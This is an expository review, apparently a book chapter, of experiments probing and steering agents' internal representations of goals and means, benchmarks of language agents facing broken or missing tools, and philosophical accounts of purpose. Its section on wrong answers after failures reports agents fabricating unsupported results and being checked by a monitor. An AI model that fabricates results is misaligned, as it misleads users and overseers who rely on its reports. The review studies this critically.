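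Its activations help explain why. In one layer, strongly negative values mark the parts of the maze the agent has not visited, and they fade as it collects each item. When the researchers set these values to zero in three of the four arms, the agent always went to the remaining one. They could also redirect it by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. A suitable increase sent it to the green key first in 94% of trials, probably because activations normally rise as the game progresses, so the agent behaved as if it already had the blue key.

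This network therefore represents where to go next and roughly how far it is through the usual sequence, and both help select its actions. Neither represents the fact that a key opens a lock, which would have given the agent a reason to skip all three keys.

Results were less clear for a network trained on Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials and craft tools. Probes of the network's activations could identify which of several candidate goals the agent was pursuing, but probes that saw only the game's input did about as well, so this is no evidence that the network represents its goal internally. Adding the directions the probes found to the activations did not redirect the agent. The researchers had more success retraining copies of the network on single tasks, such as hunting cows, and transplanting about 1% of the changed weights into the original. The original network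 then pursued the new task, but the researchers interpreted this as a strengthened reflex for that task rather than a general planner with a new goal.

### A language agent with a useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried similar changes on GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. GPT-OSS-20B is an open language model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. At each step, it receives the whole grid as text, with one symbol per cell, and chooses one move. Its task is to reach a goal cell in as few steps as possible.

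On ordinary grids, the agent's moves became less accurate as the grid grew or the walls became denser. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference. The researchers then tested three kinds of grid with keys. In the first, a locked door blocks the way to the goal, and the agent has to fetch a key. The second has a key but no door. In the third, two equally short paths lead to the goal and a useless key lies on one of them. A copy of the third grid without the key served as a control.

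| Grid | Reached the goal | Took the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key and locked door | 100% | 100% |
| Key, no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two paths, key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| Two paths, no key | 75.5% | – |

The perfect score with the door is less impressive because the agent did not have to discover what the key was for. It read in its prompt that keys unlock doors and that, if a door blocks its path, it must first fetch the key and then go to the door. It still had to recognise that the instruction applied and find its way.

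Removing the door is more informative. An agent that pursued keys for their own sake should still have gone out of its way to get them, but this agent left the key alone in 83% of runs. It therefore seems to fetch the key mostly to open the door. The other 17% of runs suggest that the agent is also weakly drawn to the key itself, although some of those pick-ups may have required no detour because the key lay on a shortest route.

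Arghal and colleagues also found that 75% of the agent's non-optimal moves in these grids went towards the key. That is 75% of a small number of errors, since fewer than 3% of the agent's moves were non-optimal. The figure also needs a baseline, because if the key lies on the opposite side of the agent from the goal, most wrong moves will bring the agent closer to the key even if it ignores the key.

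When the two paths are equally short, taking the key adds no steps, so preferring that path doesn't show that the agent misunderstands what keys are for. A person might also pick up the key in case it proved useful. An agent with no preference between the paths should take the key about half the time, and this agent took it clearly more often, in 67.3% of runs. But it might have favoured that side anyway, so a better comparison is how often it took the same path when there was no key. Arghal and colleagues say that the key lowered the success rate, but with about 100 runs in each condition, a gap of four percentage points could easily be chance.

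They conjecture that the attraction comes from the model's training text, where collecting keys usually means progress in a game. If so, the key acquired its value differently from the keys in the chest mazes, because GPT-OSS-20B could learn the association from descriptions of other games without earning reward by fetching keys in these grids. The prompt is another possible cause, since it discusses keys and doors at length even when there is no door. An experimenter could test which cause is responsible by giving the object an invented name and keeping the instructions the same. If the agent still went for the object, the instructions would be the more likely cause.

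### Probes for the map, the goal and the plan

Arghal and colleagues also recorded the model's activations on grids without keys, at a few fixed symbols immediately before the model starts reasoning and immediately after it finishes. One probe took these activations and a cell's coordinates and predicted whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor, or lay outside the grid. The researchers applied the probe to every cell to draw the map that the activations implied.

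A probe with one hidden layer classified about 70% of cells correctly. On 11-by-11 grids it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. It found the goal's true cell 83% to 99% of the time, depending on grid size, but often labelled neighbouring cells as the goal too. Its single best prediction of the goal's location was on average less than two steps off, even on the largest grids. The probe did worse on walls. The activations it read therefore contain a blurred map with the agent and the goal in roughly the right places.

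A second probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that it could not use its first guesses to work out later ones. A third estimated the distance to the goal. The results changed once the model had reasoned:

| What the probe predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each cell | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
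| Distance to the goal | Off by 3.2 steps | Off by 2.7 steps |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the activations from a broad picture of the grid towards the next move. This is plausible, since by then the model has usually written down its chosen move and no longer needs the whole map. For sequences of five or more moves, the probe did better on activations from before the reasoning, but it still got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. That is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, but this baseline is easy to beat because routes often continue in one direction for several steps. A probe that picked up only the rough direction of the goal could beat it, much as the taxi network's goal compass could guide that network without a plan.

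The researchers also asked whether the blurred map explains the agent's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were right on the map decoded from the agent's activations, which could mean that the agent was acting sensibly on a mistaken belief. But at every grid size, most of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid, and overall the true grid predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded map did. The probe may therefore have lost information that the model still had, and some of the apparent false beliefs may be errors of the probe.

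To test whether these activations influence the choice, the researchers moved the agent or the goal to another cell and copied activations from one version of the grid into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once always changed it when the activations came from the grid symbols or the last symbol before the answer. But this replaces nearly everything the model has computed at those points, so we can't tell which information mattered. Probes can read a map and a plan from the activations, but nobody has yet shown that the model uses either.

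These probes read positions, distances and moves. Their categories did not include keys or doors, so none of them tested for the relation "key opens door". Even a perfect map showing a key and a door would not establish that the model represents the key as a means of getting past the door. To test for that, an experimenter could use a grid with two keys and change only the sentence in the prompt that says which key fits the door. A probe on the activations at one of the keys would have to distinguish the two prompts, and changing those activations should then send the agent to the other key.

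### Dependencies among tool calls

A language agent that uses software also depends on means to reach its goals. To change a customer's order, for example, it may first have to look up the customer and use the resulting ID to find the order. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, looked for such links inside Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The model acted as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop.

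Sun and Kazakov recorded a dependency between two tool calls in a run if at least four consecutive characters of the earlier call's output reappeared in the later call's input, as would happen with an ID that one call returns and the other uses. They found 286 dependencies among 1,129 pairs of calls in 105 runs. They trained a linear probe to detect a dependency from the model's activations just after it wrote each call in the pair, and always tested the probe on a run left out of its training data.

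They scored the probe by the chance that it ranks a random dependent pair above a random independent one, so a score of 0.5 means guessing. Much of this can be predicted without looking inside the model, because customer-service calls tend to follow a standard order:

| Information used | Score |
|---|---|
| Order and spacing of the calls | 0.792 |
| The same, with the names of the tools | 0.823 |
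| Order, tool names and overlapping text | 0.830 |
| The model's activations | 0.869 |

The activations contain some information beyond the standard order, but the gain is modest. The comparison with overlapping text is also weaker than it seems, because the researchers defined dependencies by copied text, and a program that applied their definition would score a perfect 1. The probe may be detecting traces of the copying itself. A stricter definition, which counts only complete IDs passed under an ID label, gave a higher score of 0.947 and a larger gain over order alone. Accidental matches between short strings therefore do not explain the result.

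The probe did even better on indirect dependencies, where one call feeds a second and the second feeds a third. It scored 0.986 at linking the first call to the third, compared with 0.823 from order alone. Sun and Kazakov warn that the two kinds of dependency are not equally hard to distinguish from the remaining pairs. The probe's advantage over order was similar on one other set of multi-step tasks and smaller on another. It disappeared when the model wrote all its calls at once, where order alone already predicted dependencies very well.

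If an agent represents the fact that one tool call feeds another, that representation should not depend on which customer's ID is passed between them. Sun and Kazakov tested this by replacing an ID in a tool's output with another valid one and letting the agent continue. The swap barely changed how well the decoded dependencies matched the correct ones, with an effect size of 0.06 (the average change divided by its spread). When they emptied a tool's output, the agent had to adapt its later calls, and the decoded dependencies changed with an effect size of 0.87. They take this as evidence that the probe tracks the structure of the calls, not the particular values.

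But the two numbers measure different things, because the first is based on comparing the decoded dependencies with the correct ones, and the second on comparing them with those from the undisturbed run. By the first measure, emptying the output had no effect either. A later call should have used only 32 of the 120 altered IDs, so most of the changes could not have affected a dependency. A second experiment, on another set of tasks, is more convincing. The researchers kept the sequence of calls fixed and found an effect of 0.02 for changing a value and 0.70 for emptying an output. But emptying an output also changes the text much more, so replacing it with irrelevant text of the same length would be a useful control.

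Sun and Kazakov also intervened on the activations. They found 80 pairs of runs that began with the same tools but differed in one dependency, and copied the activations at the earlier call from one run into the other. At one late layer, this moved the probe's reading at the later call slightly towards the other run, by 0.008 on average. At a middle layer, the reading moved slightly away from it. The agent's next call never changed, either in this model or in a larger one, Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers therefore claim only that the information travels through the network, not that it controls what the agent does.

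By the definition used here, this is evidence for part of a means-end representation. The activations encode a link between two actions, which the probes of GPT-OSS-20B did not test for, but there is no evidence yet that the link helps select either action. The probe also reads the link after the agent has written both calls, so the activations may reflect that the second call used the first one's result even if the agent didn't make the first call for that purpose. Evidence of purpose would have to come from activations before the second call. Sun and Kazakov appear to have done something close to this in a side analysis. Their probe read one call at a time and distinguished calls whose output the agent later used from the rest, with a score of 0.884. But they don't compare this probe with predictions based on order or tool names. Tool names alone might predict much of the result, since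 a call that looks up a customer is nearly always useful later.

Their definition also excludes every case in which one call makes another possible without passing it any text. A call that unlocks an account so that the next call can edit it would not count, and neither would a key that opens a door. An experimenter could identify such dependencies by making the first call fail and checking whether the second still works.

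## Language agents whose tools break or silently stop working

In 2026, several groups deliberately made tools fail and recorded what language agents did next. Their experiments are large substitution tests on commercial and open models. They measure only behaviour, so we have to infer what the agents represent from where they succeed and fail.

### A broken tool and a missing tool

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that accept text and images: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three Gemini models, three Qwen3-VL models and three InternVL3.5 models. In each of 300 cases, the model read the record of a half-finished task in which a needed tool had just returned an error, and then had to choose the next action. The list of available tools included a substitute, which a language model had written to do the same job under a different name. In one case,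 "FetchAirQualityAPI" fails while the agent is planning a romantic dinner, but "GetAtmosphericPollutionData" would work.

The share of responses that switched to the substitute ranged from 37.7% for InternVL3.5-30B to 78.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the remaining responses used some other tool or retried the broken one. GPT-4o chose some other tool slightly more often (46.3%) than the substitute (42.3%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash retried the broken tool in 24.3% of cases.

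The researchers also made 100 tasks unsolvable by removing every tool with a needed ability. To stop the model from doing the job itself, they added a rule to the request. If they had removed the counting tools, for example, the rule might require the count to come from a verified counting tool and forbid visual estimates. The right response is to refuse. In another 100 tasks, they left the tools in place but stated in the request that some necessary tool or data was unavailable.

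| Model | Switches to the substitute | Refuses when the tool is missing | Refuses when the request says the task is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.3% | 75% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.7% | 16% | 72% |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 77.7% | 7% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3% | 72% | 74% |

If a model switches tools because it represents what the broken tool contributed, it should also notice when no remaining tool can make that contribution. The first three models switch equally often, but only GPT-5 usually notices. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the opposite profile. Across all 12 models, the published rates of switching and of refusing when the tool is missing correlate at only about 0.2.

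However, the two tests differ in other ways. In the broken-tool cases the model sees an error and chooses one action, while in the missing-tool cases it sees no error and has to write a whole plan. The added rule also complicates the comparison, because a model that plans to count the objects by looking at the picture has found another way to count them, and its mistake is breaking the rule. Models often break rules in whole plans even when the task is solvable. GPT-5 did so in 16.4% of its plans, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 24.4% and Qwen3VL-235B in 44.6%.

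The last column suggests that these differences are not the whole explanation. The tasks in that column also ask for a whole plan and show no error, yet Claude and Qwen refused 72% of them. They can refuse in this format when the request says that something necessary is unavailable, but they rarely work out from the list of tools that a necessary step has become impossible. Their high switching rates may therefore depend on spotting a similar tool, with little representation of what the tool does for the plan.

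Placing a useless look-alike next to the working substitute, as in the animal experiments, would help here. Sun and colleagues added useless tools from the same subject area, such as one that shows an aircraft's seat map when the task is to book a flight, but only to tasks where nothing was broken. With these distractors, the share of correct whole plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4% for GPT-5 and from 79.3% to 67.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When models chose only the next few actions, no model lost more than 6.7 percentage points. Superficially similar tools can therefore mislead even the stronger models, but we don't know how often they would do so right after an error.

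### Every way around a failure

An agent that recovers from a failure may have replanned, or it may have stumbled on something that worked. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built ToolMaze, a benchmark in which every correct way to recover is known. They assembled 270 simulated tools, modelled on real services, into task graphs in which each node is a tool call and each arrow carries one tool's output to a later tool that needs it. They listed every valid route through each graph before having a language model turn the task into an ordinary request. Another model then tried to reconstruct the steps from the request alone, and the researchers discarded any task where the reconstruction didn't match the graph.

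The 400 tasks fall into four equal groups:

- In the simplest, there is one chain of tools and no alternative to any of them.
- In the second, at least one step has a direct substitute.
- In the third, the agent can replace one sequence of tools only with a different sequence. An agent might, for example, contact a colleague by finding an email address and sending an email, or by finding a phone number and sending a text.
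- The fourth combines several such choices in a longer task.

Zhu and colleagues ran each task without a failure and with four kinds of failure, which were either announced or hidden and either temporary or permanent. An announced failure returns an error message, such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable" or "Tool Permanently Removed". A hidden failure returns a normal-looking answer with something wrong in it, such as a negative price, the weather in Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing, or a confirmed booking with no confirmation number. They intended these faults to be obvious to any careful reader. If a failure is temporary, a second attempt works. Where there are alternatives, whichever one the agent tries first fails, so the agent can't avoid the failure by luck.

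The correct response is to retry after a temporary failure, take another route after a permanent one, and stop and report the problem if there is no other route. The recovery rate is the share of runs in which the agent met the failure and then responded correctly, whether or not it finished the task. The success rate measures performance on the whole task.

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1, MiniMax-M2.7, and three Qwen models with 27, 35 and 397 billion parameters. The table gives the success rates of five of them on the same tasks with no failure and with an announced, permanent failure.

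| Model | Direct substitute: no failure | Direct substitute: tool fails | Different sequence: no failure | Different sequence: tool fails | No alternative: tool fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77% | 67% | 79% | 28% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74% | 68% | 74% | 38% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 55% | 79% | 23% | 6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 69% | 51% | 57% | 23% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42% | 39% | 36% | 18% | 3% |

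The last column shows that none of the nine models succeeded in more than 9% of the tasks where the right response was to stop. This is the same weakness seen in the missing-tool tasks, but without their main confounds, because these agents act step by step, they see an error, and the researchers haven't added a rule to the request.

The standard prompt is partly responsible, because it instructs the agent to complete every part of the request and does not mention stopping. Zhu and colleagues also tested a second prompt, in which they warned the agent that tools may fail and told it to stop and report if no available tool or approach could do a required step. With this prompt, the success rates of MiniMax-M2.7 and the three Qwen models on these tasks rose from 1–6% to 12–27%, but the models still failed most of the tasks despite the explicit instructions.

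When a tool failed, the first three models all did far better on tasks where a single other tool could replace it than on tasks that required a different sequence of tools. Without a failure, they did about equally well on both groups. An agent can find a direct substitute by comparing two descriptions. To find a different sequence, it has to work out what result the broken step was meant to produce and which other tools could together produce it. It may also have to abandon an intermediate result that the new sequence cannot use. The gap suggests that many successful switches depend on similarity between tools. But the models did find a different sequence in up to 38% of tasks, which would be hard to do by matching one description to another.

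### What a warning changes

The warning prompt had large effects, which varied with the kind of failure. These are the success rates for two of the strongest models, averaged over all four groups of tasks:

| Failure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | – | 71.3% | – |
| Announced, passing | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
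| Announced, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Hidden, passing | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Hidden, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

With the warning, Claude did almost as well after a passing error as it did with no failure at all. It evidently could retry and carry on, but without the warning it often didn't. The warning also reduced wasted effort. Zhu and colleagues measure this with a recovery cost, in which both counts of tool calls start at the failure:

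recovery cost = 1 − (fewest calls needed) / (calls made)

A failed run has a cost of 1. For announced, temporary tool failures, Claude's average cost fell from 0.49 to 0.23, partly because fewer of its runs failed.

Even with the warning, hidden failures remained the hardest to recover from. Across the nine models, the average recovery rate for temporary failures was 81% when they were announced and 28% when they were hidden. For permanent failures, the rates were 38% and 18%. To notice a hidden failure, an agent has to check whether a result is fit for the next step, and we would expect an agent that treats a tool call as a means to something to do this. But an agent that misses the failure might still represent the purpose of the call correctly and simply trust what the tool returns.

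Zhu and colleagues also report that recovery improves more slowly with model size than ordinary performance does. Among the six open models, each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in success on tasks without failures, but only 4.9 points in recovery. They conclude that recovery is a separate ability that scaling does not provide. The evidence for this is thin, because the six models come from four developers and differ in much more than size. The three Qwen models range from 27 to 397 billion parameters, yet all complete about 42% of the tasks without failures and have similar average recovery rates under the standard prompt. The trend reflects differences between developers at least as much as differences in size.

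### Working tools that change without notice

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is a psychological test in which the experimenter changes the sorting rule without telling the participant. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts it for language agents. In the main version, an agent has three groups of five tools for finding free meeting times, and only one group works at any moment. The tool descriptions are neutral, so to find out which group works, the agent must call a tool and see whether it returns a result or a bare failure signal.

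Each run lasts up to 90 turns, and the working group can change after turns 15, 40 and 65. After turns 40 and 65, Ye splits the run into three continuations. In one the working group changes back to an earlier group, in another it changes to a different group, and in the third it stays the same. All three share the same history up to the split, so any difference between them comes from the change.

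Ye's accuracy score multiplies the share of calls that go to the working group after each change:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

An agent that sends half its calls to the working group after each of two changes therefore scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Ye also counts how often an agent follows a fixed routine, calling the same set of groups on every turn between one change and the next.

| Model | Fixed routine | Accuracy | Accuracy with the adaptive prompt |
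|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | .14 | .86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | .38 | .74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 66% | .13 | .15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 66% | .25 | .32 |

GPT-5.5 had low accuracy because it usually called the working group along with one or both of the others, not because it failed to adapt. The extra calls lowered its score but didn't stop it from completing the task, which it did in 69% to 100% of turns after the last change in each schedule. The other three models more often left out the working group, especially when that group had never worked before. In one such schedule, Gemini completed the task in only 23% of turns. DeepSeek's runs tended to go either very well or very badly. Runs that had settled early on the group that later worked stayed with it and did well, but runs that had settled on another group often stayed with that one too.

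The adaptive prompt tells the agent to reuse the tool that worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek followed this advice well, while the other two models barely changed. GPT-5.5's jump from .14 to .86 is weak evidence of hidden knowledge about means, because the prompt supplies the rule. It shows that the model can track what has just worked and act on it when told to.

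An agent can pass this test without representing what any tool is for, because repeated failures would eventually lower the tool's cached value enough to cause a switch, as with the dead lever outside the food room. Failing the test is more informative, because it shows that the agent continues a routine that has stopped working, much like overtrained rats that keep pressing a lever.

A second experiment by Ye is more informative about means. Ye described the same five groups of cloud storage tools either as separate parts of one service, each returning different information, or as competing providers of the same report. GPT-5.5 called all five groups per turn under the first description and an average of 1.15 under the second. This is sensible, because the agent needs every group to collect five pieces of information but only one group to get a single report. GPT-5.5's choice of tools therefore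 depends on what it has read about how they contribute to the goal, so a fixed routine would not explain it. The other three models also called fewer groups when Ye described the groups as competitors, but Gemini settled on one that didn't work.

### Wrong answers after a failure

An agent whose tool fails can also give the user a false result. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and introduced nine kinds of fault. They classified each of the 2,100 runs with faults by its final answer, as correct, "fabricated" (stating wrong or unsupported values) or an "honest failure" (which includes giving no answer).

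DeepSeek-V4 was correct most often (67.6%) and fabricated least often (5.5%). Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly as accurate, at 62.9%, but fabricated in 19.0% of runs. The smaller of two Llama models was correct in 18.9% and fabricated in 25.9%. The kind of fault mattered more than the model:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data, no error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
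| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| File or data not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

"Fabricated" is a strong word for some of these answers. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a table. The agent wrongly assumed that it had all of them, added up the real numbers it had, and reported a total of 32,000 when the true total was 48,750. The 15.3% after a denied permission are harder to excuse, because the error message clearly shows that the data did not arrive. Some of those answers may still have come from failed attempts to get the data another way.

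Kaynar and colleagues found that, across all lasting faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for those that retried three times or more. The 20.7% includes runs in which faulty data arrived without an error, so the agent saw no failed call to retry. These results count against the explanation that agents fabricate because they retry until they are confused or run out of steps. The researchers conclude that agents mostly fabricate because they accept faulty data the first time they see it. But agents that retried three times or more were correct in only 10.9% of runs, so they mostly gave up. Agents also retry more after some faults than others, so the figures don't show that retrying prevents fabrication.

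The 6.6% in the table is the most striking figure for a substitution test. Kaynar and colleagues designed another route to the answer into every task, yet agents almost never reached it after a denied permission. In ToolMaze, by contrast, agents rarely stopped even when there was no other route. The agents in Kaynar and colleagues' tasks may have missed the alternative, or they may have seen it and reasonably treated the denial as a sign that they shouldn't have the data, in which case reporting to the user is the better response. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by saying in the prompt that any accessible source is allowed.

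Agents worked around a failure more often when it was easier to see. Researchers kept the fault at the same point and varied only what the tool returned. Agents answered correctly in 55.6% of runs when the tool returned an empty result, and in 42.0% when it returned misleading partial data. With partial data, the agents evidently could have worked around the fault more often than they did, but they had no reason to try. Adding a monitoring system had a similar effect. A stronger model watched the agent, and a program checked whether the values in the answer appeared in any tool's output. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

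### The same error in a different place

The position of an error message in the conversation can also change what an agent does. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested this on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using errors for which the right next action is clear. The agent should repeat the call after a dropped connection, correct the value after an error that names a bad one, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission.

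Models often missed even the easiest of these failures. When a temporary error appeared in the tool's own message, where software normally puts it, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters retried the call in at most 37% of cases, and one never did.

The researchers then added a sentence stating the appropriate action, either at the end of the tool's message or in a new user message that also described the failure. In some versions they also deleted the failed call from the conversation. The models always produced the same output for the same input, so any difference between two versions came from the change in delivery.

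Deleting the failed call made Llama models much worse at stopping when they should. Keeping the call and adding a new user message avoided this problem, though other arrangements worked better for some models. On ToolMaze, keeping the call and adding the message raised success after announced failures by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on 24 tasks from another benchmark that includes silent faults.

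Woo and colleagues point out that the gains on ToolMaze don't show that the models could diagnose the failures themselves, because the added sentence tells the agent what to do. The effect of the sentence's position is more relevant here. If a model chooses the right action with the sentence in one place and the wrong action with it in another, missing information can't explain the mistake. A single failed substitution test is therefore poor evidence that a language agent doesn't represent its means.

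Some mistakes may come from a tendency to repeat patterns in the preceding text. Woo and colleagues cite a study of very small models in which leaving a failed call in the conversation raised the chance of repeating it from 6% to 54%. An agent that repeats a failed call for this reason resembles the rat that keeps pressing the lever, but its habit comes from a few lines of recent text rather than hundreds of rewarded presses.

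### Three explanations for the switches

A general rule of trying something else after an error is the least likely explanation for an agent correctly replacing a broken tool. Tasks in the Agent Planning Benchmark have about nine tools on average, so an agent switching at random would find the substitute in roughly one of nine attempts. The best models found it more than three-quarters of the time. The rule may still explain many of the failures, such as GPT-4o's frequent switches to tools that could not do the job.

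Matching descriptions is a much better explanation. An agent that follows the rule "after an error, use the tool whose description is most similar" will pass nearly all the broken-tool cases and the ToolMaze tasks with a direct substitute. It will do much worse when a task needs a different sequence of tools, and it will keep going with a similar tool when it should stop. Most of the models tested show this pattern.

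The profile does not prove that the agents only match descriptions. A tool's description says what the tool produces, so an agent that compares descriptions is already using some information about which means leads to which outcome. It is unclear whether the agent also represents why the task needs that outcome. GPT-5 refused 75% of the time when a needed tool was missing, and in some ToolMaze runs agents found a different sequence. Both findings suggest that some models represent this at least part of the time.

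The third possibility is that the agents have the relevant knowledge but often fail to apply it. The best evidence comes from ToolMaze's hidden failures. The warning tells the agent to check whether results make sense, but not which result is wrong or why. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to supply that knowledge itself, and its success with hidden, temporary failures still rose from 6.8% to 43.3% with the warning. Results from other prompts are weaker evidence because those prompts state the correct response. Even the ToolMaze warning mentions that different combinations of tools may work, and that hint could explain its effect on permanent failures. A prompt that said only "tools sometimes fail" would be a cleaner test.

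An experimenter could separate matching from a fuller representation of means by copying the block on the shared stretch of Tolman and Honzik's maze. Suppose an agent has two flight-search tools that use the same database, and a third tool that phones a travel agent. The first search fails with a message that the database is down. An agent that matches descriptions will try the second search tool, while one that represents how the tools get their results will skip it and use the phone tool. On other trials, only the first search tool would be down, so the second would be the sensible choice.

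Ye's experiment has part of this structure, because all five tools in a group fail at the same time. An agent that has learned this should leave the group after one failure without trying the other four. However, Ye's main measures count calls by group, so they don't show how many tools in a failed group an agent tries before it leaves. Researchers could also apply probes like those Sun and Kazakov trained on tool-call dependencies to an open model's activations between the error and the next call, to see whether the model already treats the second search tool as useless.

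## Philosophical accounts on which reaching one end by varied means is enough

The experiments so far show what agents do when a means fails, but most don't show what the agents represent. That matters less according to one family of philosophical views, on which acting for an end is simply reaching it by different means as obstacles require.

William James (1890) gave the best-known illustration of this idea in *The Principles of Psychology*. Iron filings fly straight to a magnet, but if someone covers its poles with a card, they press against the card forever instead of going round it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way to her. The filings' path is fixed, so whether they reach the magnet depends on accidents, whereas Romeo's end is fixed and his path can vary indefinitely. James concluded that pursuing ends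 and choosing means is "the mark and criterion of the presence of mentality".

Physiologists of James's day had already run a substitution test. When acid irritates the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. After they amputated that foot, the frog often used its left foot instead. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes argued that no mere mechanism would do this, since pulling one trigger of a double-barrelled shotgun does not fire the other barrel when the first is unloaded. James repeated the argument without endorsing it. But a second reflex that starts when the irritation lasts would produce the same movement, so the frog might just have two responses that it tries in a fixed order.

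For James, intelligent action required the agent to have an idea of the unrealized end, and this idea had to help determine what the agent does. He treated varied means as evidence of such an idea. Several later writers dropped this requirement from the definition and kept only the behaviour.

### Tolman's docile rats

Edward Tolman, whose maze with a shared stretch was described earlier, took this step in *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932). He defined a response as expressing a purpose if the animal is ready to resort to trial and error and then select, gradually or suddenly, the trials that reach the end more efficiently. He called this readiness to learn "docility", a notion he took from the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry. Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917) had provisionally defined an action as purposive if its agreement with the agent's expectation determines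 it. Tolman's definition lets an observer check for purpose by watching the animal's behavior.

The cached agent outside the food room meets Tolman's definition of docility when it stops pressing the dead lever and comes to use the key instead. A network that plans well but can no longer learn might not meet it. Docility is therefore a better measure of learning than of knowledge of means. Tolman's own maze experiment was a stricter test because it examined the rat's first choice after a path was newly blocked.

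### Torpedoes, clocks and feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) applied the concept of purpose to machines. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with something else. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement has no such final condition.

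They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the remaining error. In the simplest case, a device at position xₜ moves a fixed fraction k of the distance to a goal at position g:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + k (g − xₜ)

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − k. If k is 0.5, the error halves every time. If k is 2.5, the error is multiplied by −1.5, so the device overshoots and each swing is wider than the last. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared such overshooting to a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. More sophisticated systems also predict, as a cat does when it chases a mouse by running towards where the mouse will be.

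A simple torpedo of this kind fails James's test. If a net hangs between it and the ship, steering around the net would at first increase the error, so feedback holds the torpedo against the net, as the magnet holds the filings against the card. To get around the net, the torpedo would have to measure the error along open routes, which requires information about which routes are open. The taxi network's goal compass has the same limitation when used alone.

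The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the account covers too much, since nearly everything that moves ends up in some definite relation to something else. A stone that rolls downhill and stops against a tree seems to qualify, and the words "may be interpreted" do little to exclude it. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year. The chapter *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes them asking what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a human or a mechanism is steering a car that is chasing a man to run him down. Taylor answered that people do not have to watch their own behaviour to discover their purposes.

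Requiring negative feedback excludes the stone, because no signal from the tree corrects its course. The requirement still counts thermostats and torpedoes as purposive, and the two sides disagreed about whether that is too broad. Taylor's point about self-knowledge is true of people, but it doesn't help an experimenter studying a rat or a torpedo.

### Counting the circumstances

Richard Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), put the idea of varied means in a more exact form. Let e be the state of a system, f a set of surrounding circumstances and Γ the goal. Together, e and f cause a chain of events. Braithwaite called the set of circumstances in which the chain reaches the goal the "variancy":

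φ = { f : the chain caused by e and f reaches Γ }

A system's variancy, φ, is the set of circumstances in which it would reach the goal. Its behaviour is plastic if those circumstances vary and it reaches the goal in them by different causal chains. A system with a larger variancy can cope with more circumstances.

Three circumstances are possible outside the food room: everything works, the lever is dead, or bricks fill the doorway. The cached agent and the agent with a world model both get the food in all three, so they have the same variancy if the goal is "food". If the goal is "food at a profit", the cached agent fails in the third case because its wasted effort cancels the value of the food. How plastic an agent appears therefore depends on how we describe its goal.

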